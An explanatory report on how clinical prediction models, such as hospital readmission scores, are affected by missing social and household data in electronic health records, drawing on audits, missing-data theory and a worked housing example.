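# How Clinical Prediction Models Perform When Social and Household Data Are Missing

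## Clinical prediction models, social data and what it means for data to be missing

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the risk of an outcome. The outcome may be a disease the patient already has or a future event, such as a stroke or a return to hospital. Doctors use the estimate to decide who should get a further test, a treatment or closer follow-up. Most of the data come from the electronic health record (EHR), a health service's digital record of a patient, which has coded fields for diagnoses and laboratory results and free text for notes. EHRs contain a lot of data on blood chemistry but usually little on rent, food, transport or who else lives at home, although all of these affect health.

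Hospital readmission shows how such a model works. Sharma, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*, studied 5,371 patients discharged from general medicine at an Australian hospital, of whom 1,024 (19.1%) had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. The researchers fitted several models to 32 variables from each patient's record, including age, diagnoses, blood results, frailty, earlier admissions and whether the patient lived at home. They also tested the LACE index, a score from 0 to 19 that many hospitals already use. LACE has four inputs: length of stay, whether the admission was acute, the burden of other illnesses, and emergency department visits in the previous six months. Patients who score 10 or more are considered high risk and might get an early clinic appointment or a visit from a nurse.

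LACE has no input for social circumstances. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, a review, warns that the score may underestimate risk for this reason, especially in older patients. Kliewer and McGillen (2024), in *Inpatient screening for social determinants of health*, provide some direct evidence that the omission could matter. Among the 80 Pennsylvania inpatients they questioned, 42.5% of those with at least one social need returned within 30 days, compared with 15% of those with none. The sample is small, and this difference does not prove that adding social data would improve a model that already counts earlier admissions.

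### Person, household and neighbourhood

WHO's *Social determinants of health* (2025) defines these determinants as "the conditions in which people are born, grow, work, live and age", together with the wider forces that shape daily life. The lower people's income and schooling, and the more deprived their neighbourhood, the worse their health and the fewer healthy years they have.

Individual-level data describe the patient's own circumstances and usually come from screening questions. *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes* (Kukhareva, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) lists typical questions from American records, such as how hard the patient finds it to pay for basics like food and heating, and whether the patient was unable to pay the rent or mortgage on time at any point in the past year.

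Household data describe the size, type and combined income of the patient's household. NACHC's *PRAPARE* (2016), a questionnaire for American community health centres, asks for the number of family members at home and their combined income. Each figure is hard to interpret without the other, because an income that supports one person comfortably may leave six short of food. Household type is also informative, since a patient who lives alone may have nobody to fetch a prescription.

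Area-level data are neighbourhood averages that analysts look up from the patient's address. One example is the Social Vulnerability Index, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built from census measures. The Australian readmission study used a similar index of disadvantage. Almost every record has an address, so area-level values are rarely missing, which makes them a tempting substitute for the patient's own answers.

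The index is a rough substitute for self-reported data. Brignone, LeJeune and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reported Social Determinants of Health and Area-Level Social Vulnerability*, compared it with 841,874 screening assessments from an American insurer and its affiliated hospitals. In the most vulnerable fifth of areas, 22.7% of assessments showed a social need, about twice the 11.2% in the least vulnerable fifth, but more than three-quarters showed none. Because few respondents lived in the most vulnerable areas, only 12,097 of the 120,769 assessments that showed a need came from there, compared with 28,892 from the least vulnerable areas.

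### How a value comes to be absent

Social data are often missing because nobody asked the patient. *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care* points out that general practices are unlikely to record a social fact unless it bears directly on the patient's care, and that some practice software makes certain facts easier to enter than others. Sometimes staff ask and the patient declines to answer. The PRAPARE questionnaire includes "I choose not to answer" as an option on most of its questions.

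In other cases, the fact is recorded only in a note. A nurse may have typed that the patient's daughter has moved away, but a model that reads only coded fields will not receive that information. According to *Bias in medical AI*, when social support is recorded at all, it is especially likely to appear only in notes.

Information can also be lost when it passes between organisations or clinicians. Kukhareva and colleagues note that variables may be altered or omitted when many organisations' records are combined in one shared database. In *Screening for Health-Related Social Needs Among Inpatient Adults*, 62% of 155 patients on one ward reported an unmet need, but the discharge summary, the record of the hospital stay for the next doctor, mentioned it for only 27% of those with a need. American patients often use several health systems with separate records, as *Imputation and Missing Indicators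 for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* observes, so an answer given in one may never reach another.

Finally, a hospital may not collect the item at all. The field is then empty for every patient there, regardless of income, and a model trained with that field at another hospital has to make predictions without it.

These situations can all look identical in a spreadsheet. HL7, a body that sets standards for exchanging health data, has a draft standard for social data, *SDOH Clinical Care*, with separate codes for a question that nobody asked, one the patient declined, one the patient could not answer, and an answer withheld for privacy. *Evaluating Redundancy and Biases in EHR Social Determinants of Health Data Screening* (Powers, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026) shows one practical use of such distinctions. It used data on 1.8 million patients in North Carolina to test for demographic bias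 in whom staff asked and, separately, in who declined.

### A blank does not mean "no need"

It is easy to treat an empty field as good news. *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* shows how wrong this can go. Of 1,330,201 patients in 113 American health systems, staff had screened 244,155 for social risks, and 61,414 of those, or 25.2%, had at least one. An analyst who reads every blank as "no need" would divide 61,414 by the whole 1.33 million and conclude that 4.6% of patients have a social risk. (The 25.2% may not hold for the unscreened patients either, since they may differ from the screened ones. It is still a far better guess than 4.6%.)

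Imputation, or filling in missing values with estimates, can introduce the same error less visibly. A common shortcut, which Sharma and colleagues used for their categorical variables, is to insert the most frequent value. Most patients who answer a social screening question report no need, so this method records "no need" for every patient whose answer is missing.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Brignone and colleagues counted a declined answer as an assessment with no need. Few patients declined, but few reported needs either. A transport need was recorded on 10,988 assessments, and patients declined to answer the transport question on 5,199. If all of those patients did lack transport, the true count would be nearly 50% higher, but nobody knows how many did. Blanks also had two meanings. After a face-to-face or telephone interview, a blank meant that staff had not asked the question,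 whereas on a tablet or online form it meant that the respondent had skipped it.

A recorded "no" can also be wrong. In *Hospitalized patients' health-related social needs* (O'Leary, Pollack and colleagues, 2025), research staff asked 413 inpatients at a Chicago hospital the same screening questions that hospital staff had asked them. Hospital staff recorded a housing need for 28 patients and a food need for 37, while the researchers recorded 52 and 68. Differences in wording cannot explain the gap, since both groups used the same form. Nurses asked the questions during the admission assessment, when they had urgent work to do and patients were often at their sickest. O'Leary and colleagues also suggest that patients may hold back from clinical staff for fear of bias. A false "no need" can therefore enter the record without any value being missing, and methods for handling missing values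 will not correct it.

### Three missingness mechanisms

How an analyst can safely handle missing data depends on why the data are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin formalised the usual classification of these reasons in 1976, according to *Moving Beyond Medical Statistics*.

A value is *missing completely at random* when its absence is unrelated to any data, recorded or not. For example, a printer might drop the housing page from one batch of questionnaires, which goes to whoever happens to come in that morning. The patients who did get the page are a fair sample of all the patients.

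A value is *missing at random* when its absence is related only to data that the analyst can observe. The name is misleading, because the gaps may follow a strong pattern. Suppose patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, answer the food question less often than other patients, but within each group, those who are short of food answer as often as those who are not. The record shows who has Medicaid, so an analyst can correct for the difference.

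A value is *missing not at random* when its chance of being missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, patients who have lost their homes may leave the housing question blank out of shame. A homeless patient would then be more likely to have a blank than a housed patient with the same age, insurance and diagnoses, and no one could detect this difference from the record.

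Real data seldom show which of these mechanisms applies. In *Patient-Portal Compared with Supplemental In-Office Tablet Screening for Health-Related Social Needs*, 37% of 24,597 primary care patients completed the questionnaire. Black patients and patients on Medicaid completed it less often, yet they made up a larger share of those with unmet needs. This pattern rules out "completely at random" but fits either of the other two mechanisms, because telling them apart would require the missing answers. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data via Missingness Fingerprints* describes the mechanism in clinical data as rarely known and often mixed.

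The absence of a value can itself help a model predict the outcome, which statisticians call informative missingness. For example, doctors are less likely to order a white blood cell count for a patient who is doing well, so the lack of a result is a mildly good sign.

### How to count a model's errors

The most common measure of performance is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a random patient who has the outcome a higher risk than a random patient who does not. For example, suppose two patients who returned to hospital had predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three who did not had risks of 30%, 10% and 5%. The patient who returned has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs, all except 15% and 30%, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Readmission is hard to predict. In the Australian study, LACE reached 0.61 and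 the best of the fitted models reached 0.63.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the predicted risks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in 894 women, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

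A model that is well calibrated overall can also be badly calibrated within groups. Suppose that 50 of those 100 patients have unstable housing and 15 of them return, while only 5 of the other 50 do. The total is 20, as predicted, but the model has underestimated the first group's risk by ten percentage points and overestimated the second group's by the same amount. Without a housing field, it has little information with which to distinguish the two groups.

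Doctors need a threshold to act on a predicted risk, and the false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model places below that threshold. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the LACE threshold of 10 flagged 549 of the 1,024 readmitted patients and missed 475, a false negative rate of 46%. It also flagged 1,657 of the 4,347 patients who were not readmitted. A lower threshold would miss fewer patients but raise more false alarms, and Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the medical consequences of each error. A common threshold for the ovarian model is a 10% risk, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each patient with cancer who gets the right operation. At that threshold, the model missed 20 of 434 cancers, or 5%.

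### Three questions that are easy to confuse

To test whether social data improve a model, researchers train one model with the social inputs and another without them, then compare the two. Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) did this with intensive-care records from Boston in *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*. They found that area-level social data did not improve predictions of readmission or death for patients in general. This result may not hold for individual-level data. In the earlier work that Yang and colleagues review, researchers who had patients' own answers generally reported gains, though often for one outcome in one specific group of patients.

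A model trained with social data can predict poorly when those fields go blank after training, even if including them never improved its predictions. In *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery*, an area-level index contributed to the predicted risks of readmission, but adding it did not make the predictions any better. This can happen when inputs overlap. Suppose patients who are behind on rent also visit the emergency department more often. A model trained without the rent field will put more weight on emergency visits and recover much of the missing information. A model trained with both fields divides the weight between them, and the weight on emergency visits stays the same when the rent field goes blank. How inaccurate the predictions become depends partly on what the software puts in the empty field.

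An average error rate cannot show whether missing social data affects some patients more than others. Suppose that missing data caused a hospital like the Australian one to overlook 20 more of its 1,024 readmitted patients. The false negative rate would rise from 46% to 48%, which few people would notice. If all 20 came from a group of 100 readmitted patients with unstable housing, the rate in that group would rise by 20 percentage points. Yang and colleagues saw some of this unevenness when they added area-level data, which did not improve predictions for their patients overall but made predictions fairer in some subgroups.

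## Audits of health records: how much social information is missing, and what can replace it

In the largest audit of American records, every social screening question lacked a recorded answer for more than two-thirds of patients. Kukhareva and colleagues carried out the audit in Epic Cosmos, which pools de-identified records from health systems that use software from Epic, the largest American EHR vendor. They studied 12,031,927 adults with type 2 diabetes, about a third of all Americans with the disease. Each had at least one visit, procedure or laboratory test between 2022 and 2024. These patients should have some of the best social data of any large group, because they see clinicians often, which gives staff many chances to ask, and because their treatment depends on what they can afford to eat.

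The audit covered 11 questions about money, food, housing, transport and violence by a partner. Completeness, the share of patients with a recorded value, can differ between groups simply because one group is older or goes to different hospitals. Kukhareva and colleagues therefore randomly sampled 5,000 patients from each of six racial and ethnic groups and adjusted for age, sex and the organisation that supplied the record. Adjusted completeness ranged from 11.2%, for American Indian and Alaska Native patients on emotional abuse by a partner, to 31.5%, for White patients on whether they had worried that their food would run out.

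These figures look much better than past ones, partly because they count something different. In 2013, fewer than 2% of American hospital stays had any diagnosis code for a social problem, according to research cited by Kukhareva and colleagues. A diagnosis code records only that a patient has a problem, whereas a screening question also records when a patient has none.

The Cosmos percentages overstate how much current information is available, because the researchers counted each patient's latest answer, however old it was. They also understate how much social information hospitals have collected, because Cosmos receives answers only to Epic's standard questions, not to those hospitals wrote themselves. A model that needs all 11 answers would have complete data for at most about 14% of White patients, because only that share had answered the least complete question. None of the 11 questions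 covers who lives with the patient, so the audit doesn't measure the completeness of household data.

Both completeness and need varied between groups. The last column of the table gives the share of patients living in the most vulnerable quarter of postal areas, as ranked by the socioeconomic part of the Social Vulnerability Index.

| Group | Answered the food-worry question (adjusted) | Of those who answered, had worried about food | Of those who answered, had fallen behind on rent or mortgage | Live in a highly vulnerable area |
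|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 31.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% | 19.3% |
| Black | 30.2% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 48.3% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 27.5% | 13.0% | 8.6% | 41.1% |
| Hispanic | 27.3% | 13.8% | 8.4% | 46.0% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 27.1% | 10.5% | 10.0% | 19.4% |
| Asian | 25.4% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 16.1% |

Four of the groups had less complete data than White patients on every question. The shortfall was smaller for Black patients and statistically clear only for financial strain.

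These differences rule out "missing completely at random", but the audit cannot show which of the other two mechanisms applies. Data on partner violence may be "missing not at random". Most American states require clinicians to report injuries from domestic violence to the police, and Kukhareva and colleagues note that this may deter patients from disclosing abuse. A patient who fears a police visit may skip the question or falsely answer "no", and a false "no" is not recorded as missing.

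### Counting needs instead of answers

At Johns Hopkins, a health system based in Baltimore, the pattern by race appears to be reversed. In *An examination of the availability and characteristics of social needs data*, Hatef, Kitchen and colleagues (2026) searched flowsheets (the structured forms that staff fill in during care), diagnosis codes and two internal registries for 1,042,184 patients from 2016 to 2023. They found a documented social need for 63,595 patients, or 6.1%. Of these patients, 40.2% were Black and 10% were Hispanic, and both characteristics were associated with more documentation in regression models.

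The two audits' results differ largely because they counted different things. Kukhareva and colleagues counted patients who had answered a question, whatever the answer, while Hatef and colleagues counted patients with a recorded need. The second count depends on both how common needs are and how often staff record them, so a group with more needs can have more entries even if staff ask its members about them less often.

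The Cosmos data can produce both results. Hispanic patients were less likely than White patients to have answered the food-worry question, but those who did answer were more than twice as likely to report worry. As a result, 53,922 of all 1,636,802 Hispanic patients (3.3%) had a food worry on record, compared with 150,872 of 7,635,134 White patients (2.0%). An auditor who counted answers would conclude that Hispanic patients have the poorer documentation, and an auditor who counted needs would conclude the opposite. (Staff at Johns Hopkins may also have asked Black and Hispanic patients more often. A count of needs cannot settle that.)

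Reading a blank as "no need" can also hide part of the difference between groups. Among patients who answered, Hispanic patients were 2.2 times as likely as White patients to have worried about food. If an analyst fills every blank with "no", the ratio falls to 1.7.

Records that list only patients' needs are harder to use in a prediction model than records of all their answers. A patient without a need never gets an entry, so whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. This is called "missing not at random", and here it results from how needs are recorded, even when patients are willing to answer.

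Patients with a documented social need at Johns Hopkins were also sicker. They averaged 2.31 on the Charlson index, a score for the burden of serious disease, compared with 0.84 for other patients, and 69.5% of them had been in hospital, compared with 6.1%. These percentages imply that about 43% of hospital patients had a documented need, compared with about 2% of everyone else. Social hardship does put people in hospital, but it is unlikely to be twenty times as common among those who have been there. Much of the gap probably arises because hospital patients are more likely to have a nurse or social worker complete a form about their needs. In a readmission model, this field would reflect both poverty and earlier hospital stays, which the model usually includes already.

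### Who fills in the field

Whether social information is recorded can depend more on the design of the form than on the patient. *Documentation and review of social determinants of health data in the EHR* (Wang, Pantell and colleagues, 2021) covers 36,726 hospital stays over one year at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The form that nurses complete at admission had long included a question about housing, and nurses answered it in 86.0% of stays. At the start of the year, the hospital also switched on Epic's new questions about food, transport and money. These were on a separate page that staff did not have to open, and they used them in 0.03% of stays, or about 11.

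Emergency departments have even less time for such questions. In *Characterizing emergency clinician engagement with social drivers of health data among patients*, clinicians entered social data in fewer than 1% of 17,103 emergency encounters. Questionnaires that patients complete themselves also have gaps. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* notes that some patients cannot use an online portal and others are reluctant to disclose sensitive needs.

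Highly complete records can still be inaccurate. The Chicago nurses in O'Leary and colleagues' study also asked about housing at admission, but they recorded far fewer needs than the researchers did.

The social facts found in Canadian records also depend on what staff routinely ask. Namneet Sandhu and colleagues searched the charts of 10,659 admissions to four Calgary hospitals between 2017 and 2022 for nine social facts. They report in *Are hospitals capturing Social Determinants of Health in patient health records?* that marital status was recorded most often, followed by homelessness and living alone. Ethnicity, immigrant status and refugee status were among the least recorded. The order was similar in Canadian family practice, where *Assessing the capture of sociodemographic information in electronic medical records* found marital status in 51.0% of records and occupation in 47.2%, but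 race in only 1.4% and gender identity in 0.8%. The common items are ones that receptionists or doctors have traditionally asked everyone about, which are not necessarily the best predictors of health.

In Calgary, older patients, patients with more chronic conditions and those with longer stays were more likely to have social facts on file. The record contains all three characteristics, so an analyst can adjust for them, which makes "missing at random" at least a plausible starting assumption. But if staff add social facts gradually over a long admission, an audit of finished charts will find more than a model had available on the first day. If a developer trains a model on finished charts and runs it at admission, its inputs would then have many more missing values than the training data did.

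Recording habits also vary between organisations. *Variations in social care need reporting amongst GP practices in England* attributes the differences between practices to both local systems and individual clinicians' habits. A blank entry can therefore be weak evidence that a patient has no social care need in some practices, but uninformative in others.

### American screening rules and their withdrawal

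Federal rules briefly gave American hospitals a financial reason to ask about social needs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the country's main public insurance programmes, withholds a quarter of the annual payment increase from hospitals that fail to report its quality measures. Two of those measures were the share of inpatients whom staff had screened for social needs and the share of screened patients who had a need.

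CMS no longer requires hospitals to collect social data, although Kukhareva and colleagues describe it as doing so. It removed both social screening measures from the inpatient programme, starting with the 2024 reporting period (Quality Reporting Center, *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program*, 2026). It removed them for psychiatric facilities in a rule published in August 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and later for outpatient departments, rural emergency hospitals and surgery centres (ICD10monitor, *CMS removes SDoH reporting in OPPS CY 26 Final rule*). CMS cited cost when it proposed the inpatient change, according to a summary by the American Society of Hematology. Its latest inpatient rule adds quality measures for diabetes, blood clots and advance care planning but none for social screening (CMS, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026).

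A second change affects diagnosis codes. American hospitals receive more money for a stay if the patient has certain additional conditions, which CMS classes as complications or comorbidities. Ten codes for homelessness, inadequate housing and unstable housing lost that status on 1 October 2026, according to AHIMA's *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026). CMS's data showed that patients with these codes used nearly as many resources as the classification requires. But the agency argued that the codes describe social circumstances and that only medical conditions should determine severity, according to RACmonitor's *CMS Proposes Removal of Homelessness as a CC*.

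Neither change stops hospitals from screening, and many may continue because they use the answers to arrange help. But hospitals now have less incentive to record the answers, although it is too early for an audit to show the effect. Housing codes seem the most likely to be left empty, since hospitals had a direct financial reason to enter them. The Cosmos audit covers patients seen up to the end of 2024, so its completeness figures may be too high for 2027. A model trained on records from those years could face a recording shift, where the values staff record, and the patients they record them for, change between training and use. Its developers might not notice, because an empty housing field looks the same whether the hospital has stopped asking or the patient has somewhere to live.

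In 2018 the Canadian Institute for Health Information made it mandatory for hospitals to code homelessness. Richard (2025), in *Opportunities to Enhance Coding of Homelessness in Canadian Hospital Administrative Data*, reports that the mandate more than doubled the number of cases that hospitals identified, although they still miss 25%. Two-thirds of the patients with the code were not homeless at the time but had a history of homelessness in their records. That history may well help a model predict illness, but a hospital that used the code to identify patients who currently need shelter would be wrong about most of them.

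### Neighbourhood averages as a stand-in

When patients' own answers are missing, the easiest replacement is an index for the area where they live. In Cosmos, about 99% of patients in most groups had a value for one such index, the Social Vulnerability Index. The exception was American Indian and Alaska Native patients, at 94.7%. They also had the highest recorded rate of homelessness (5.4% of those who answered).

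An area's vulnerability is a poor indicator of whether an individual patient has a need. In Brignone and colleagues' comparison, most assessments from the most vulnerable areas recorded no need, and most assessments that did record a need came from other areas.

An area index can also understate need across a whole group. In the Cosmos table, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients were no more likely than White patients to live in a highly vulnerable area (19.4% and 19.3%). Yet among patients who answered the question, 10.0% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients had fallen behind on rent or mortgage payments, compared with 4.0% of White patients. A model given only the area's socioeconomic score would have almost the same input for both groups. Only a minority of patients answered, and Kukhareva and colleagues caution against comparing needs between groups for that reason,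 but a gap this large would be hard to attribute to selective answering alone.

How vulnerable a group appears depends on which part of the index is used. On the housing and transport part, 47% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients lived in highly vulnerable areas, compared with 30% of White patients. Another part measures the proportion of residents who belong to racial and ethnic minorities or speak limited English. About 72% of Asian patients lived in the top quarter of areas on this part, although they reported the least food worry of any group. Adding the four parts together will therefore raise the apparent vulnerability of many patients for reasons that have little to do with money or food.

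An area average is an even weaker substitute for household data. The household part of the index measures the proportions of older people, children, single-parent families and people with disabilities in an area, so it cannot show whether a particular 80-year-old patient lives alone or with a daughter. Kukhareva and colleagues used the 2018 index by ZIP code (the American postal area), and its values were several years old by the time of the visits they studied.

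Area data can still be useful, because neighbourhoods can affect health through air quality, shops and distance to a clinic, and an index may capture some of that. The index is then a feature in its own right, and labelling it "patient's income" is a mistake even if it is available for every patient.

### Reading the notes

Clinical notes contain social information that is never entered in coded fields. Mehta, Lyles and colleagues (2023), in *Social Determinants of Health Documentation in Structured and Unstructured Clinical Data*, compared notes with coded fields for 4,283 patients who received primary care for diabetes at UCSF in 2018 and 2019. They wrote search rules for seven kinds of social problem, ran them over 30,288 notes, and had reviewers read the matches to see which were real.

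| Problem | Patients with a diagnosis code | Patients whose notes matched the search | Patients with a confirmed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 14 | 510 | 222 |
| Social isolation | 16 | 313 | 197 |
| Employment | 4 | 358 | 197 |
| Money | 4 | 211 | 113 |
| Housing | 26 | 427 | 111 |
| Food | 39 | 157 | 102 |
| Education | 4 | 71 | 35 |

The notes recorded money problems for 113 patients, but only 4 had a code for them. The searches also produced many false matches, and for housing only about a quarter of the matches were real. One false match came from a patient who volunteered at an animal shelter. Another, for financial hardship, came from "poverty of thought", a psychiatric term. Other notes described somebody else, such as the patient's unemployed son. If a hospital fed the raw matches into a prediction model, most of the patients labeled as having a housing problem would not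 have one.

More careful algorithms do much better on some social facts. Martin, D'Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health from Inpatient Electronic Medical Records*, developed theirs on 8,999 Calgary admissions from January 2019 and tested them on 8,839 from January 2018. The positive predictive value, which is the share of an algorithm's positive findings that are correct, was 99% for language barriers, 98% for living alone, 96% for unemployment and 88% for retirement. These algorithms may have done better than the UCSF searches partly because clinicians tend to record living alone in much the same words each time, while housing trouble can take many forms.

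Of the Calgary patients recorded in the notes as living alone, 12% had a partner according to their coded marital status. The partner may have moved into a care home, or the couple may have separated without anyone updating the form. Marital status, the social fact that Calgary hospitals record most often, is therefore an unreliable guide to whether anyone is at home to help.

An algorithm can have a high positive predictive value and still miss most of the patients who have the problem. If it flags ten patients as lonely and is right about all ten, its positive predictive value is 100%, even if it misses another ninety lonely patients. To count the missed patients, reviewers have to read notes the algorithm didn't flag or ask the patients. The UCSF reviewers read only the flagged notes, so they couldn't count the patients the algorithm missed.

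Clinical notes appear to record only a fraction of the hardship that patients report when asked directly. The UCSF notes showed a food problem for 2.4% of patients and a money problem for 2.6%. When staff in the Cosmos health systems asked patients with diabetes, between 5.0% and 13.8% had worried about food, depending on the group, and between 31% and 44% reported some financial strain. The comparison is rough because the populations differ and the Cosmos definition of strain is very broad, including patients who find it "not very hard" to pay for basics.

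Language models, which researchers have increasingly used for this work in 2025 and 2026, can address one of these two problems. Because they process whole sentences, they can distinguish an unemployed patient from a patient with an unemployed son, so they should make far fewer false matches than a keyword list. But they cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, which tested language models at Nantes University Hospital, found that social information was often missing from the free text as well. Doctors there wrote about substance use, a familiar medical risk, but often overlooked other social circumstances. The hospital is a regional specialist centre, and its doctors tend to concentrate on medical care more than general practitioners do.

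Extracting social information from clinical notes replaces one pattern of missing data with another. Clinicians record a social fact when they hear it and think it relevant, which is more likely when a patient is in hospital for weeks or has a discharge that goes wrong. An analyst who assumes that patients have no social need because their notes don't mention one makes the same mistake as an analyst who assumes this from a blank field, and may be more confident because the software has processed every page.

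### Inferring needs from the rest of the record

Hospitals can also predict missing social facts from data they do have, such as diagnoses, missed appointments, insurance and address. Coverage can be almost complete, because the model produces an estimate for anyone with a record. But when researchers tried hand-written rules and machine learning, both identified patients with social needs only poorly to fairly, and both performed worse for patients who were non-White or Hispanic. Several of these groups also have the fewest answered questions in Cosmos, so the estimates are least reliable for many of the patients who would need them most.

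Such a model's inclusion criteria can exclude people too. *Development of a Social Risk Score in the Electronic Health Record* describes a score that Johns Hopkins researchers built from record data. They included only adults who had a valid address and at least one eligible encounter in each of two years. Both criteria are statistically reasonable, but someone who sleeps in a car may have no valid address, and someone who avoids doctors because of the bill may have too few encounters. The researchers also used previous social needs, taken from diagnosis codes and a registry, as an input. The Johns Hopkins audit showed that such entries are sparse and much more common among people who have been in hospital.

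An inferred need can also add only a limited amount to a clinical prediction model. Suppose software uses emergency visits, insurance and postcode to estimate that a patient has a 30% chance of unstable housing. If the readmission model already has those inputs, the estimate adds no new facts about the patient. It may still help by combining the inputs usefully, particularly if the developers learned the combination from a larger set of patients who had answered the housing question. But two patients with identical records will get the same estimate, even if one lost their home last week.

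### Linking to national registers

In the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, researchers can fill the gap without asking patients or searching their notes. They can link health records to population registers, which hold the income and household composition of nearly every resident. One Dutch prediction model was developed with data linked in this way. Linkage provides facts about the individual, and its coverage does not depend on whether clinical staff had time to ask.

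Income data in population registers usually arrive after a delay, so a register may show last year's salary for a patient who has just lost a job. A registered household may not match the real one, for example when a couple has separated but both still use the old address. Undocumented migrants and some homeless people are absent, so the remaining gaps are concentrated among people in severe hardship. Privacy rules often confine linked data to secure research systems, so a hospital may help build a model with register data but not have those data when a patient arrives. The United States has no equivalent population register, so its hospitals depend on questions to patients, clinical notes and estimates.

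## Theory: what a model loses when a feature is absent

When a patient's record has gaps, the best possible prediction is the average outcome among all patients with the same recorded values and the same gaps. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, express this as a formula, which in simplified notation reads:

best prediction = E(Y | O, M)

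Y is the outcome, for example 1 if the patient returns to hospital and 0 if not. O is the set of observed values, and M is the list of which fields are blank. E means the expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is its probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The prediction is best in that no other rule based on O and M has a smaller average squared error (the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome).

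M belongs in the formula because patients who leave the housing question blank may differ from those who answer it, even when their ages and diagnoses match. In principle, each pattern of blanks therefore needs its own model. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) point out in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* that d fields that can be blank have 2^d possible patterns, so the number grows quickly. The 11 social questions in the Cosmos audit alone would produce 2,048 patterns.

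In practice, only some of these patterns occur. Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, proposed fitting a separate model to each pattern that occurs. They showed that minimising the expected error within each pattern also minimises it overall, because the overall error is an average of the errors in each pattern, weighted by how common the pattern is. This argument may fail for the AUC, which also compares patients who have different patterns. Nor does it help with rare patterns, which may have too few patients to fit a model well.

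### Why the ideal never improves when a feature goes

Someone who has housing data can always ignore them, so the best prediction rule that can use them does at least as well as the best rule that can't, measured by either squared error or AUC.

For squared error, it is possible to calculate exactly how much is lost. Let r₂ be the best prediction with the feature and r₁ the best prediction without it. The error of the smaller model then has two parts:

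Y − r₁ = (Y − r₂) + (r₂ − r₁)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product averages to zero. To see why, take all patients who have the same values for every input, including the feature. They share the same r₂ and r₁, so the second part is a constant for them, while the first part averages to zero because r₂ is the rate at which the outcome occurs among them. This leaves:

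average squared error without the feature = average squared error with it + average of (r₂ − r₁)²

The last term can't be negative, and it is zero only if the feature never changes the prediction. Removing a feature that is strongly related to the outcome can therefore lose nothing, if the other inputs contain the same information. Josse and colleagues give the extreme case of two identical inputs, so when one is blank, the other supplies its exact value. Social features usually overlap only partly with the rest of the record, so removing one loses some information, but less than its own relationship with the outcome would suggest.

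### A worked example with housing

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a readmission model uses two inputs, unstable housing and an earlier hospital admission. The risk of readmission is 10% for patients with neither, 20% for those with one and 40% for those with both.

| Housing | Earlier admission | Patients | Risk | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | Yes | 120 | 40% | 48 |
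| Unstable | No | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| Stable | Yes | 160 | 20% | 32 |
| Stable | No | 640 | 10% | 64 |

In total, 160 patients return and 840 don't, which makes 134,400 pairs of one patient who returns and one who doesn't. A model with both features gives the returning patient the higher risk in 64,512 of these pairs and gives both patients the same risk in 49,536. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (64,512 + 24,768) / 134,400, or 0.664.

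Suppose the developers remove housing and refit the model. Of the 280 patients with an earlier admission, 80 are readmitted, so the model gives each a predicted risk of 28.6%. Of the 720 without one, 80 are readmitted, so each gets a predicted risk of 11.1%. The AUC falls to 0.631. The predictions still add up to 160 readmissions, so the model is well calibrated overall, but it is badly calibrated within both housing groups. Among the 200 unstably housed patients, the predictions add up to 43 readmissions (120 × 28.6% + 80 × 11.1%), but 64 occur. Among the other 800, they add up to 117, but 96 occur.

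A different failure occurs if the developers keep the trained model unchanged, or "frozen", and the housing field is blank when the model is used. Suppose the software treats every blank as "stable". The model then predicts a 20% risk for patients with an earlier admission and 10% for the rest. It ranks patients in the same order as the refitted model, so its AUC is the same. But its predictions add up to only 128 readmissions, which is 32 too few. The entire shortfall is among unstably housed patients, for whom the model predicts 32 readmissions instead of 64.

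| Model | AUC | Predicted readmissions, all patients (160 occur) | Predicted, unstable housing (64 occur) | Predicted, stable housing (96 occur) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.664 | 160 | 64 | 96 | 0.1248 |
| Refitted without housing | 0.631 | 160 | 43 | 117 | 0.1283 |
| Frozen, every blank read as "stable" | 0.631 | 128 | 32 | 96 | 0.1304 |

The last two models have the same AUC, but they could lead a hospital to make different decisions. Suppose the hospital sends a nurse to every patient with a predicted risk of 25% or more. The refitted model would flag all 280 patients with an earlier admission, while the frozen model would flag nobody because its highest prediction is 20%.

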